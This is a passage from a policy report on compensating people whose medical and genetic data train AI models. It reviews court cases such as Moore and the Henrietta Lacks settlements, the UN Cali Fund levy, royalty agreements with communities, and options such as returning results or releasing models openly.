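The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 his doctor at UCLA, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had already arranged to use parts of it for research. For the next seven years he had Moore travel from Seattle to give blood and other samples, and denied that they had any commercial value. Golde developed a cell line from the samples, and the university patented it. One company gave Golde rights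 to 75,000 shares and promised him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. That sum rose by $110,000 when a second company joined the deal.

The court let Moore sue Golde for hiding his interests, but not for conversion, the legal wrong of taking or using someone else's property. The majority reasoned that state law already left patients little control over tissue after surgery, and that the patented cell line was a different thing from Moore's cells. It also feared that scientists would face lawsuits over samples whose history they didn't know. This reasoning would probably apply more strongly to a model's weights, which are further removed from a patient's record than a cell line is from a spleen.

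In *Greenberg vs. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc* (2003), a federal court in Florida considered the claims of donors who had done far more than Moore. Families affected by Canavan disease, a fatal genetic disorder, gave the researcher Reuben Matalon tissue and money and helped him find other families. His team isolated the gene in 1993. The hospital patented it, then charged royalties and restricted testing. The judge dismissed five of the families' six claims, including the property claim, which he thought "would cripple medical research". He let the claim of unjust enrichment proceed. Under that doctrine, someone who accepts a benefit may have to pay for it if keeping it for free would be unfair, and the families had put their own time and money into what looked to him like a joint project. Under a settlement later that year, the hospital could still charge for tests,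 but scientists looking for a cure could use the gene for free.

The third case, *Washington University v. Catalona*, was about who controlled a collection of samples. William Catalona, a prostate cancer surgeon, moved to another university in 2003 and asked his patients to have their samples sent there. About 6,000 agreed. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the samples belonged to Washington University because the patients had given them away. The court held that patients could withdraw from the research but could not have their samples sent elsewhere.

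None of these rulings concerned a trained model, and none binds the whole country. Alaska and Florida, among other states, have laws that make DNA test results the property of the person tested, so a team should check those laws and their exceptions for research. Where no such law applies, it can assume volunteers own no part of the model. Anything they receive will come from a contract, a statute or goodwill. A patient group that raised money and built a registry has a better claim to compensation than Lorraine, who gave blood and answered questions.

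### The Lacks family

In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman from Maryland, without her knowledge. Laboratories have grown the cells ever since as the HeLa line, which contributed to the polio vaccine and much else. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Johns Hopkins says it never sold or profited from the cells, but that many companies have patented ways of using them.

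Henrietta Lacks's family first won a say over how data from her cells is used. In March 2013 European scientists published the HeLa genome without asking the family, whose members share parts of it, and withdrew it after the family objected. That August NIH reached an agreement with the family that included no payment. Researchers who want the genome apply through dbGaP, and a working group that includes family members reviews their requests. Those who use the genome acknowledge Lacks in their papers.

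In 2021, Henrietta Lacks's estate began suing companies for profiting from her cells. Its lawyers relied on unjust enrichment, the claim that had survived in Greenberg, and argued that the companies kept profiting long after everyone knew where the cells came from. Thermo Fisher Scientific settled in 2023. PBS's *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells* (2026) reported that Novartis settled in February 2026, and Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026) reported a third settlement, with Viatris, in March. In *Henrietta Lacks*, the estate's law firm, Seeger Weiss, lists a suit against Ultragenyx as still active.

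All three settlements are confidential, so they set no legal rule or price. They suggest that large companies would rather pay something than have a jury hear the case. A volunteer who signed a consent form would be in a weaker position than the Lacks family, because Lacks signed nothing about research. The 2013 agreement is the more useful model for a data repository because its terms are public and it gave the family a continuing role in deciding who uses the genome.

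### Ways to share

A team that wants to do better than the law requires has six main options:

| Method | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers it | How anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual payment | The study or a company | Each participant | Giving data, or later sales | Participants know whether the money came |
| Levy into a common fund | Companies above a certain size | Communities and public projects | Yearly revenue or profit | Company accounts, if the fund may inspect them |
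| Royalties or shares | The company that signed the contract | A community, patient group or hospital | Sales, milestones or the sale of the company | Audit rights in the contract |
| Returned results and data | The research team or its funder | Participants and repositories | The end of an analysis | The funder, through progress reports |
| Open release of the model | The developer or its funder | Anyone able to run it | Publication | Anyone can try to download it |
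| Free or cheap access | Whoever hosts the model | Institutions that supplied data | Supplying the data | The institutions, when they log in |

### Paying individuals

If a company earned $100 million a year from products developed with a model trained on All of Us data and paid 0.1% of that revenue to participants, 747,000 people would share $100,000. Each would receive about 13 cents, less than the postage to notify them. With revenue of $10 billion, each would receive about $13. All of Us has given volunteers $25 for providing samples, and the company would need almost $19 billion in revenue to pay every participant that much once.

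If the data came from only 1,000 people with a rare disease, the same levy would pay each of them $100 a year. Individual payment may therefore suit a patient registry, but for a national cohort nearly all the money would be spent on finding participants and sending the payments.

LunaDNA, an American company, tried paying people for their data with shares in the business. Under an offering that regulators cleared in 2018, a person who contributed a whole genome received shares worth about $21. The company closed in early 2024.

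Ethics boards worry that payment will lead people, especially poor people, to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Thirteen cents is too little to do that, and a payment now for data that a hospital has held since 2008 can't have influenced the decision to give it. The worry is reasonable when a recruiter offers several hundred dollars for a genome, because the volunteer can't take the data back once it has spread. Paying everyone the same modest sum for their time, whatever they decide about AI training, avoids most of the problem. Consent forms also shouldn't use the prospect of royalties to attract volunteers, since most research earns none.

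### A levy into a common fund

The largest attempt at a common fund is the Cali Fund, which countries created in 2024 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the UN treaty on nature. Companies that profit from open "digital sequence information", which includes DNA sequences from plants, animals and microbes, would pay towards protecting the places and communities the data came from. The convention does not cover human genetic material, so the fund is relevant to a base model that a company trains on other species but not to Lorraine's genome.

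Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a company should pay if it benefits directly or indirectly from sequence data and exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. The listed sectors include artificial intelligence, drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology and plant breeding. Universities and public databases are not expected to pay. At least half the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities.

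The two rates, 1% of profit and 0.1% of revenue, produce the same sum for a company with a 10% profit margin. An AI company with $100 million in revenue and no profit would owe $100,000 at the revenue rate and nothing at the profit rate. The decision doesn't specify who chooses between them.

Paying into the UN biodiversity fund is voluntary. Contributors receive a certificate that they have met their obligations for the year, but nobody audits companies that don't pay. Governments may pass laws to encourage payment, but an adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) that none has done so or is discussing it. American model builders are under even less pressure to pay because the United States has never joined the UN biodiversity convention.

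By October 2026, about twenty months after it opened, the fund had collected $7,085 from three companies, and two others had pledged $3,571. The UN had hoped for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, according to Sherrington and Healy (2026) in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*. At the revenue rate, a single company with sales of $50 million would owe $50,000, about seven times the total collected. The first contributor was TierraViva AI, an AI start-up that uses public sequence data. It explained in a letter to the convention's secretariat that it was too small to be expected to pay but was giving $1,000 anyway (TierraViva AI, 2025).

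Drug companies have argued that the design is at fault. Sherrington and Healy found that the companies' international federation called the rates "premature" and "commercially unrealistic" and wanted companies to choose how much to give. It also wanted a guarantee that a contribution would replace any payment due under national laws. That guarantee is a fair request, since a certificate is worth little if a country can charge again for the same data. Letting companies choose the amount is harder to defend when the present rates are already voluntary.

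Courts and companies have warned that payments to donors will slow research. This levy should slow it less than a property right would, because it is charged on a company's yearly income and scientists can use the data without negotiating. Universities pay nothing. The burden could still grow if several treaties and countries each added their own levy, and the paperwork would be harder on a small company than the 0.1% itself. Almost nobody has paid the levy, so there is no evidence yet of how it affects research.

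The federation also complains that the fund misjudges how companies use sequence data. A drug may depend heavily on one bacterial genome or on none. Tracing a foundation model's value to a particular source is close to impossible. The standard way of dividing credit, the Shapley value, measures how much a dataset improves the model when added to every possible combination of the others. For a pool of 40 cohorts, an exact answer would require training on about 1.1 trillion combinations. Approximations need less computation, but they can assign almost no value to each cohort because the other 39 provide most of the same information, even though the model could not exist without cohorts.

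A levy on total revenue makes tracing unnecessary. It is somewhat unfair, because a company that barely uses sequence data pays at the same rate as one that depends on them. That seems acceptable at 0.1%, but much less so at 5%.

Countries discussed the fund at COP17, the Convention on Biological Diversity's October conference in Yerevan, and approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision, the convention's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the two rates and proposed studying a charge on particular products and services. It would also let the fund start paying out before the next conference, in 2028, if it reaches $150 million.

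It makes sense to set a minimum sum before dividing the money among countries. Under the draft's formula, $10,000 of a $100,000 levy would be split equally among the eligible countries, giving each of 140 countries about $71. With a total of $150 million, each equal share would be about $107,000. Like individual payment, a common fund fails if it spreads a small sum too widely. A single company's levy would be better spent on one clinic or training programme.

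The supplying countries also have objections. In August the African Group and 20 countries rich in biodiversity asked for a review of the fund's governing documents, Third World Network (2026) reported. The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, warned that the mechanism must not become another way to commercialise the Global South's genetic resources without consent (in Forest & Finance, *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17*, 2026). Paying into a fund doesn't secure consent, since a company can pay 0.1% for data that a community never wanted to release.

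### Royalties and shares for communities

South Africa has shown that binding agreements can produce substantial payments, but its first well-known attempt produced little. The San had long chewed the hoodia plant to suppress hunger, and the state research council had patented its active ingredient. A 2003 agreement entitled the San to 8% of the council's milestone payments and 6% of its royalties. Unilever dropped the hoodia product in 2008, before it reached the market. By then the San had received less than $100,000 in milestone payments.

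The rooibos agreement of 2019 had better terms for the San and the Khoi, whose knowledge of the plant predates the tea industry. Processors pay them 1.5% of the price that farmers receive for the raw tea. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand (about $700,000), which the two peoples divided equally. The Cali Fund has raised about a hundredth of that worldwide. The rooibos agreement raised more because South African law requires companies that use indigenous plants and traditional knowledge commercially to have a benefit-sharing agreement. The payments also depend on sales of an existing product, so the San and Khoi did not have to wait for an invention.

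Both agreements concern plants. Deals over human genomes are rarer, and there is less of a record of payments from them. Variant Bio, an American company that looks for drug targets in the genomes of under-studied populations, has pledged 4% of its revenue to the communities it works with. Like the hoodia royalties, the pledge depends on future income, which may take a decade to arrive, so communities do well to ask for something at the start too.

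Without benefit-sharing terms, research on African samples has led to disputes. In 2019 Stellenbosch University in South Africa asked the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain to return DNA samples from Indigenous communities after whistleblowers accused it of planning to commercialise a gene chip designed with African data. Sanger denied wrongdoing. *Trust Is Not the Problem* (2026) argues that African mistrust of biobanks is a rational response to past exploitation and weak governance, and that institutions should earn trust through binding benefit-sharing. Evidence from rooibos and the Cali Fund also suggests that benefit-sharing commitments need to be binding.

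Patient groups have sometimes negotiated good terms because they controlled something that researchers needed. Patrick and Sharon Terry, whose children have the rare disease PXE, founded PXE International and built its blood and tissue bank. Scientists who wanted samples had to agree to share any patent rights and revenue. When researchers found the PXE gene, Sharon Terry became a co-inventor on the patent. Families affected by Canavan disease had to sue because they had given researchers similar help without a contract.

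The largest payment went to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a charity that supplied money rather than data. In return for royalties, it helped to fund early drug development at Aurora Biosciences, which the drug company Vertex acquired in 2001. The foundation sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion in 2014. A group that supplies only data can't expect a payment that large, but the case shows why the group has to agree a contract before any discovery.

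Hospitals can also take shares in a company. Several English NHS trusts gave Sensyne Health, a medical AI company, access to de-identified patient records in return for royalties and stock. Some received shares worth about £2.5 million at the company's flotation price, but by 2022 the shares had lost almost all their value. A royalty on sales would also have paid little. But shares also give a hospital a financial reason to want the company to succeed, which is awkward when the hospital is supposed to police how the company uses its patients' records.

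### Results, models and access

Some participants would benefit far more from information about their health than from a royalty. All of Us began returning health-related DNA results in 2022, and the programme expected 3% to 5% of people to carry a variant linked to a serious condition such as inherited breast cancer. At 3%, that would be about 16,000 of the 535,000 people whose genomes are now available to researchers. Lorraine's hospital could not simply return results this way, because a research laboratory sequenced her frozen blood, and American rules generally require a certified laboratory to confirm a result before a doctor uses it in a patient's care.

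In August 2026 NIH proposed that researchers in all NIH-supported clinical studies give participants a plain-language summary of their study's overall results, unless there is a good reason not to. The summary would cover the study's aim, main findings, limitations and possible implications. Individual results, such as a volunteer's own laboratory values, are a separate matter. The comment period closed on 26 October.

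The proposal suits studies that end and produce a finding, and training a model does neither. A team that works only with coded records may also fall outside NIH's usual definition of clinical research, which centres on direct contact with people. The hospital could still apply the idea by sending volunteers a one-page report each year that explains which models used the cohort's data, who has access, what researchers learned and what went wrong. This would cost far more than 13 cents per person, but it would give Lorraine useful information, including what she needs to decide whether to withdraw.

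Research teams can also return what they made from the data. Cleaned files, corrected diagnoses and new measurements save the next user months of work, and UK Biobank applies the same principle by requiring researchers to return a model's weights. These returns mainly benefit other scientists, although participants gain indirectly if more studies follow.

Open release goes further by giving the model to everyone, including companies that would otherwise have to pay for it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, was trained on an archive that scientists built over decades, largely with public money. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 for free and, with a European public institute, did the same for more than 200 million predicted structures. Access to AlphaFold 3 is more restricted. Academics can apply for the weights for non-commercial work, while DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic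 Labs, uses the technology to design drugs. Nothing in the archive's terms required DeepMind to keep the later model open, so a public funder that wants open weights in return for its data has to write that into the agreement.

NIH's current rules block the open release of models trained on controlled-access genomes. Even where open release is allowed, free weights are most useful to those who have the processors and staff to run them. A rural hospital that supplied records may gain nothing from being able to download the model.

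Hosted access would help that hospital more. In 2018 Moorfields Eye Hospital in London was to have five years' free use, at all its sites, of any product resulting from a system DeepMind had trained on its scans to detect eye disease. A deal like this is easy to check and benefits patients like those who supplied the data. But the benefit depends on the system becoming an approved product, and the free period can end just when a hospital has come to rely on that product. Institutions that supplied no data would pay, which is a fair way to cover the host's costs, provided small public hospitals get a lower price.

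### The public's claim

Taxpayers paid for most of the data that the Genesis Mission is meant to pool. The White House order that launched the mission says it will "multiply the return on taxpayer investment", and requires the Energy Secretary to arrange partnerships to "maximize public benefit". He must also set clear policies on who owns, licenses and commercialises the mission's inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. The Energy Department's annual report to the President must describe commercial activity arising from the partnerships.

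The order leaves open what counts as public benefit. It sets no royalty, price limit or duty to keep models open, and nobody outside the government can enforce it. One reading is that the public benefits through new medicines, jobs and taxes, as it has from most federal research. The serious argument for this approach is that a royalty on every discovery could discourage companies from developing any. However, patients may then pay a high price for a drug that their taxes and records helped create.

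Existing law gives participants no share of the proceeds. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university can own inventions it makes with federal grants, and it must share royalties with the inventors. If the heart study led to a patent, Lorraine's investigators could receive part of the income. The government keeps a licence to use the invention. It can also force the owner to license it to others in some circumstances, but it did not use this power in the law's first four decades.

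Officials could give participants a share of the benefits without new legislation, since the department already has to draft standard partnership agreements. An agreement might require a company that adapts a model to Lorraine's cohort to pay a 1% royalty on sales above $50 million of any product it develops with the model. The royalty would go into a fund that the volunteers help to run, and an outside accountant could inspect the sales figures. At $100 million in annual sales, the royalty would be $500,000 a year, or $50 for each of the 10,000 volunteers. The fund could pay to confirm genetic results in a certified laboratory and to keep the address list up to date, so that the hospital can reach the 4,000 people it has lost contact with.

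The hospital and the department would have to agree these terms before the company gets access, because afterwards the company has the model, the courts are unlikely to help, and the volunteers have nothing left to bargain with.
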